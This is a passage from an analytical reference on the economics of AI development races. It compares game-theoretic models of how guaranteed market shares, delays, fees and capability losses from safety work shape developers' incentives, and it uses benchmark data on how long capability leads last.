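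When development itself is dangerous, sharing is meant to weaken effort. The table adds a guaranteed share to Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example with a sensitivity of 1. Each firm receives a quarter of the market whatever happens, and the two compete for the other half. The figures are the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, which is also the hazard it will accept to keep developing when its rival has stopped. This calculation is not in their paper.

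| Firm's position | No guarantee | A quarter guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 27% a year | 16% a year |
| Level | 50% a year | 25% a year |
| One year behind | 73% a year | 26% a year |

The guarantee most affects the firm that is behind, which has the strongest reason to keep going. When the firms are level, it also moves the latest date at which they stop from five years to two and a half, and cuts the chance of a disaster by then from 71% to 27%.

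### Leads in today's market

Leads in published AI capability have recently been short. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 passed Kimi K3 within days and took first place. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, so any advantage it had from exclusive access to them was brief.

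A measured change at the top of an index reflects only released models. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. No public evidence confirms this. If it is true, a laboratory can look level with its rivals while being months ahead. Amodei's account of holding back Mythos from February to June at least describes a gap that outsiders could not see in the released products.

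The length of a lead is also a poor guide to what the loser earns. If customers find it hard to switch, as Choi and colleagues expect, a developer could keep its lead in customers after losing its lead in quality. But if the best model's developer runs out of chips, it could lose its lead in customers while its model is still the best.

Revenue would be better evidence than test scores, but the run rates that AI companies announce need careful interpretation. A run rate is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and it is usually unaudited. High revenue at the second-largest company would show that second place is worth something, but the incentive to rush depends on how much more the company would have earned by being first. A second-placed company's revenue can grow quickly while its market share, and with it q, falls.

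Several developers sell competing models and the lead changes hands, so today's market fits a gradual loss better than a sudden one. This evidence doesn't determine the size of q, and it concerns products that rivals can replace within months.

### If the last lead is decisive

Tan argues that the final stage of the race will be different because a rival would have nothing left to win. AGI would make intellectual work almost free, improve its own successors and give its owner military, economic and political dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a similar view. *Against racing to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The post opposes racing and argues that international cooperation could secure most of the same benefits at a much smaller risk.

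One possible mechanism is that better in-house models give a laboratory a head start in building the next one. Korinek and Vipra (2025), whom Choi and colleagues cite, think the leader could pull further and further ahead this way.

Gan's equations show how a constant lag in time could turn into a large gap in capability. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the 18-month takeoff period to 1 at its end, and progress speeds up so much that the second half of the scale takes only about three months. The table, calculated from those equations, gives the follower's capability when the leader reaches 1, with both labs at full speed.

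| Follower's lag | Follower's capability when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.75 |
| 3 months | 0.49 |
| 6 months | 0.29 |
| 12 months | 0.10 |

Six months into the takeoff period, a lab three months behind would be at 0.04 and the leader at 0.10. At the end, the same three-month lag is a gap of half the scale. In Gan's model, the odds of winning depend only on the number of months between the labs, so they may understate the value of a lead in the last stage. The acceleration is an assumption too. A lab that could copy the leader's findings would also catch up faster than the table suggests.

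For states, second place might still be worth a good deal. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, includes a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If a state kept a working nuclear deterrent, it would not lose its independence the day a rival built AGI, and Tan's assumption that second place gets a share near zero would be wrong.

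If Tan is right about the prize, sharing it becomes much harder. A court could enforce a windfall clause against a company that had won a market, but a state or company with the dominance Tan describes could refuse to pay. Its rivals would foresee this and not count the promised share when deciding how fast to develop AI.

Nobody can test in advance whether the final lead will be decisive, but developers act on what they expect. Han and colleagues point out in the journal version of their paper that belief in a race can make it real through its consequences. Suppose second place would be worth 0.45 of the prize in an ordinary market and nothing if the last lead proves decisive. If developers are certain of an ordinary market, imitation in the short race with s = 1.5 favours safety when the setback risk is above 0.40. If they think a decisive lead is as likely as not, the threshold is 0.62,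 even if several firms could in fact have shared the market.

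## Delay compared with a cost in money or in capability

In the short race, a careful developer spends 1 per round on precautions and needs 100 rounds to finish, while an unsafe rival needs 67. The delay accounts for almost all of the careful developer's disadvantage.

### One race with three kinds of cost

The table uses Han and colleagues' numbers (a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a market worth 4 per round) and assumes that nobody detects unsafe work. The careful developer pays a fee of 1 per round in every row, and the second and third rows each add another penalty. Payoffs are averages per round, before allowing for setbacks. Only the last row is a case from the paper, and the comparison was made for this reference.

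| What safety costs | Careful, rival careful | Careful, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival careful | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Care spreads above a setback risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee only | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 | 2% |
| The fee and a weaker system | 51 | 1 | 102 | 52 | 66% |
| The fee and a delay (speed ratio 1.5) | 51 | 0.6 | 152.4 | 77 | 78% |

When safety costs only a fee, both developers finish together and split the prize. A careful developer averages 51 whatever its rival does, and an unsafe one averages 52 if it avoids a setback. Being careful is therefore the better choice for each developer once the setback risk exceeds 1/52, or about 1.9%. It becomes better for the two developers together at the same point, so there is no dilemma zone.

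In the second row, both developers still finish in round 100, but the careful one has a slightly weaker system, and the developer with the better system takes the whole prize. Care is still better for the pair above 2%, but it spreads only above 66%. The size of the weakness makes no difference, because any gap decides the race.

The delay raises the second threshold to 78%. To discourage care as much, a fee would have to be enormous. With a fee of m per round and no delay, a careful developer averages 52 − m and an unsafe one 52(1 − p_r), so care spreads above a setback risk of m/52. Setting this equal to 77.5%, the unrounded threshold for the delay, gives

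$$m=0.775\times 52\approx 40.3$$

A delay of 33 rounds therefore deters a developer as much as a safety programme that consumes more than three-quarters of its average income. The developer could not pay for such a programme out of current income, because it earns only 2 per round from the market before the prize arrives.

Most of the matching fee of 40 reflects the loss of first place. The fee would still be about 35 if the careful developer finished one round late instead of 33. The fee for the full delay would also be about 35 if developers cared about total payoffs instead of average payoffs per round.

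### Subsidies, leads and common rules

A government can cancel a fee by paying it. In the first race, a subsidy of 1 per round to careful developers makes care worthwhile at any setback risk above zero. In the race with the delay, the subsidy has to make up for a lost prize. At a setback risk of 60%, care would spread only if careful developers received about 20 per round, or a fifth of the prize over 100 rounds. The subsidy would not make careful developers faster, so if a single developer turned it down and cut corners, the unsafe system would still arrive first.

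A loss of capability changes which developer is ahead only if it is larger than the leader's lead. Suppose one developer's system would be 3 points better than its rival's if both took the same care, and safety lowers capability by 2 points. The leader can then be safe and still take the whole prize. It averages 101 per round if safe and 102 if unsafe, so safety is the better choice when the setback risk is above 1%. If safety lowers capability by 4 points, an unsafe rival overtakes a safe leader. In this example, the rival would want to be unsafe unless its own setback risk exceeded 99%.

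A delay can also change the order in which developers finish, and it postpones the delayed developer's payoff. If all developers face the same delay, the order stays the same but their payoffs still come later. In the 2020 race, two careful developers each collect 5,100 in total, compared with 5,133 for two unsafe ones that avoid setbacks, but they wait 33 rounds longer for most of it. A fee or loss of capability shared by all developers also keeps the order the same, but it does not postpone their payoffs.

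The effects of safety work on time, money and capability become harder to separate when a developer can't raise more money. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips moves 10% of its computing power from development to safety, and its progress is proportional to the computing power that remains. A 12-month project then takes 13.3 months. If the laboratory can buy 11% more chips, it still finishes in 12 months and safety costs only money. Whether safety adds expense or delay therefore depends on the supply of chips and capital as well as on the safety work itself.

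### A model that charges safety to capability

In a 2016 journal article, Armstrong and colleagues model teams that compete on a score equal to capability minus safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is large enough for complete safety. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% if enmity is 1 and 60% if enmity is 0.5. Two tied teams take no precautions. The leader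 in effect gives up its lead in exchange for safety, and each unit of safety lowers its score by the same amount however fast the technology is advancing.

Emery, Park and Trager object, in the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the tiniest advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model wins the race with certainty. In Emery and colleagues' model, a better score only raises a team's chance of winning, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how strongly it does so. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limiting case of infinite decisiveness. Emery and colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous under most settings, because cutting corners improves a team's odds more.

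The same change lowers the threshold in the second row of the table. If the careful developer's weaker system still beats an unsafe rival's 20% of the time, care spreads above a setback risk of 46% instead of 66%. If it wins 40% of the time, the threshold is 19%, and at 45% it is 11%. A cost in capability can therefore act almost like a fee or almost like a lost race, depending on how much a small difference in quality matters to whoever awards the prize.

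### From months to points of capability

Time and capability can be converted into each other if the rate of progress is known. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In an analysis that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI dates the change in pace to April 2024 and estimates a rate of about 15 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. At these rates, a developer that makes no progress for three months falls about 4 points behind where it would have been.

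The most recent record fits this estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 by mid-September, a gain of 3.5 points in about three months. The gaps between leading developers can be much smaller. Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model when it set its record, or about three weeks of progress at the trend rate. The uncertainty in each score is larger than this lead, so it isn't clear that Anthropic was ahead.

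A delay of a given length loses more capability relative to rivals when progress is faster, because rivals improve more during it. Epoch AI's rate before April 2024 was about 8 points a year, so a three-month delay lost 2 points then and nearly 4 afterwards. At the earlier rate, a leader 3 points ahead could pause for three months and stay in front, because its rival would need four and a half months to catch up. At the later rate of 15 points a year, the rival would need less than two and a half months, so the same pause would lose the lead. A safety feature that makes a system 2 points weaker causes the same loss at either rate.

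This assumes that the lead is fixed in points. If rivals follow by copying, their lag may instead be fixed in months. Faster progress then widens the leader's advantage in points but doesn't change how long it can pause without losing the lead.

Converting between months and points at a single rate is also imprecise. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, and an earlier Epoch AI comparison paired three months with about 7 points. Both work out to roughly 2 points a month, compared with 1.2 from the trend.

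Part of the difference probably arises because the record rises in jumps. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 150.9 in April 2026, when the best closed model stood at 158.6. The first closed model to beat GLM-5.1's score had appeared less than five months earlier and scored 153.1. If the gap is measured against the next release instead of the trend line, a three-month delay can mean a gap of 6 or 7 points.

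The rate also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, but those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Lags also differ by measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with four months on the general index. The general index therefore may not show how far a three-month delay would set back a developer competing for customers in law or medicine.

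### When the late system is better

Converting months of delay into points of capability assumes that the waiting developer's system does not improve in the meantime. In Qi's release game it keeps improving, and the follower ends up with the better product, so counting the follower's delay as a loss of capability would get the sign wrong.

The conversion also leaves out the value of testing that only informs the developer, as in Choi and colleagues' model. Suppose a system has a 55% chance of being unsafe and passes a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems. The chance that it is unsafe falls to about 20%. The test doesn't change the system's benchmark scores, so the index would record only the later release. For a hospital or a bank, the test result could easily be worth more than 4 points.

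A developer can also hold back a finished system while it works on the next one. It then gives up revenue and its public position, but not necessarily capability. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 still reached the top of Epoch AI's index in June, though only narrowly. We can't tell from one case how much the wait set Anthropic back, since nobody knows how far ahead it would otherwise have been. Multiplying four months by 14 points a year would not answer this, because that calculation assumes development stopped, and Anthropic only delayed a release.

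### Before moving a conclusion between models

Several policy conclusions depend on the kind of cost a model assumes. The following points are worth checking before applying a result from one kind of model to another.

- **Whether the careful developer still finishes at the same time.** If so, subsidies can be small, and a developer can afford to be careful alone. In the race with a delay, neither holds.
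- **Where the money comes from.** A fee that a developer pays out of a fixed computing budget is a delay, and results for fees don't apply to it.
- **How much a small gap matters.** Conclusions from models in which any lead wins everything, such as Han and colleagues' race and the 2016 model, overstate the pressure to cut corners if customers respond gradually. They may be right for a decisive final lead.
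- **Who has to obey the rule.** Exempting one rival from a fee gives it a small cost advantage. Exempting it from a six-month wait may give it the prize.
- **What transparency reveals.** In the 2016 model, teams that know each other's capabilities can take more risks, because the leader sees exactly how little safety it can afford. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races, and that in others public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster news that a rival has stopped generally helps. Those results are about different information, so an argument against publishing capability scores isn't an argument against verifying a pause.
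- **Whose system can cause the disaster.** Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. Emery and colleagues also let the loser's precautions matter and find that the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each side relies on the other's efforts. A rule that slows only the leader could then leave the more dangerous system untouched.
- **How the model counts time.** Results that rest on averages per round may not hold for a single prize.
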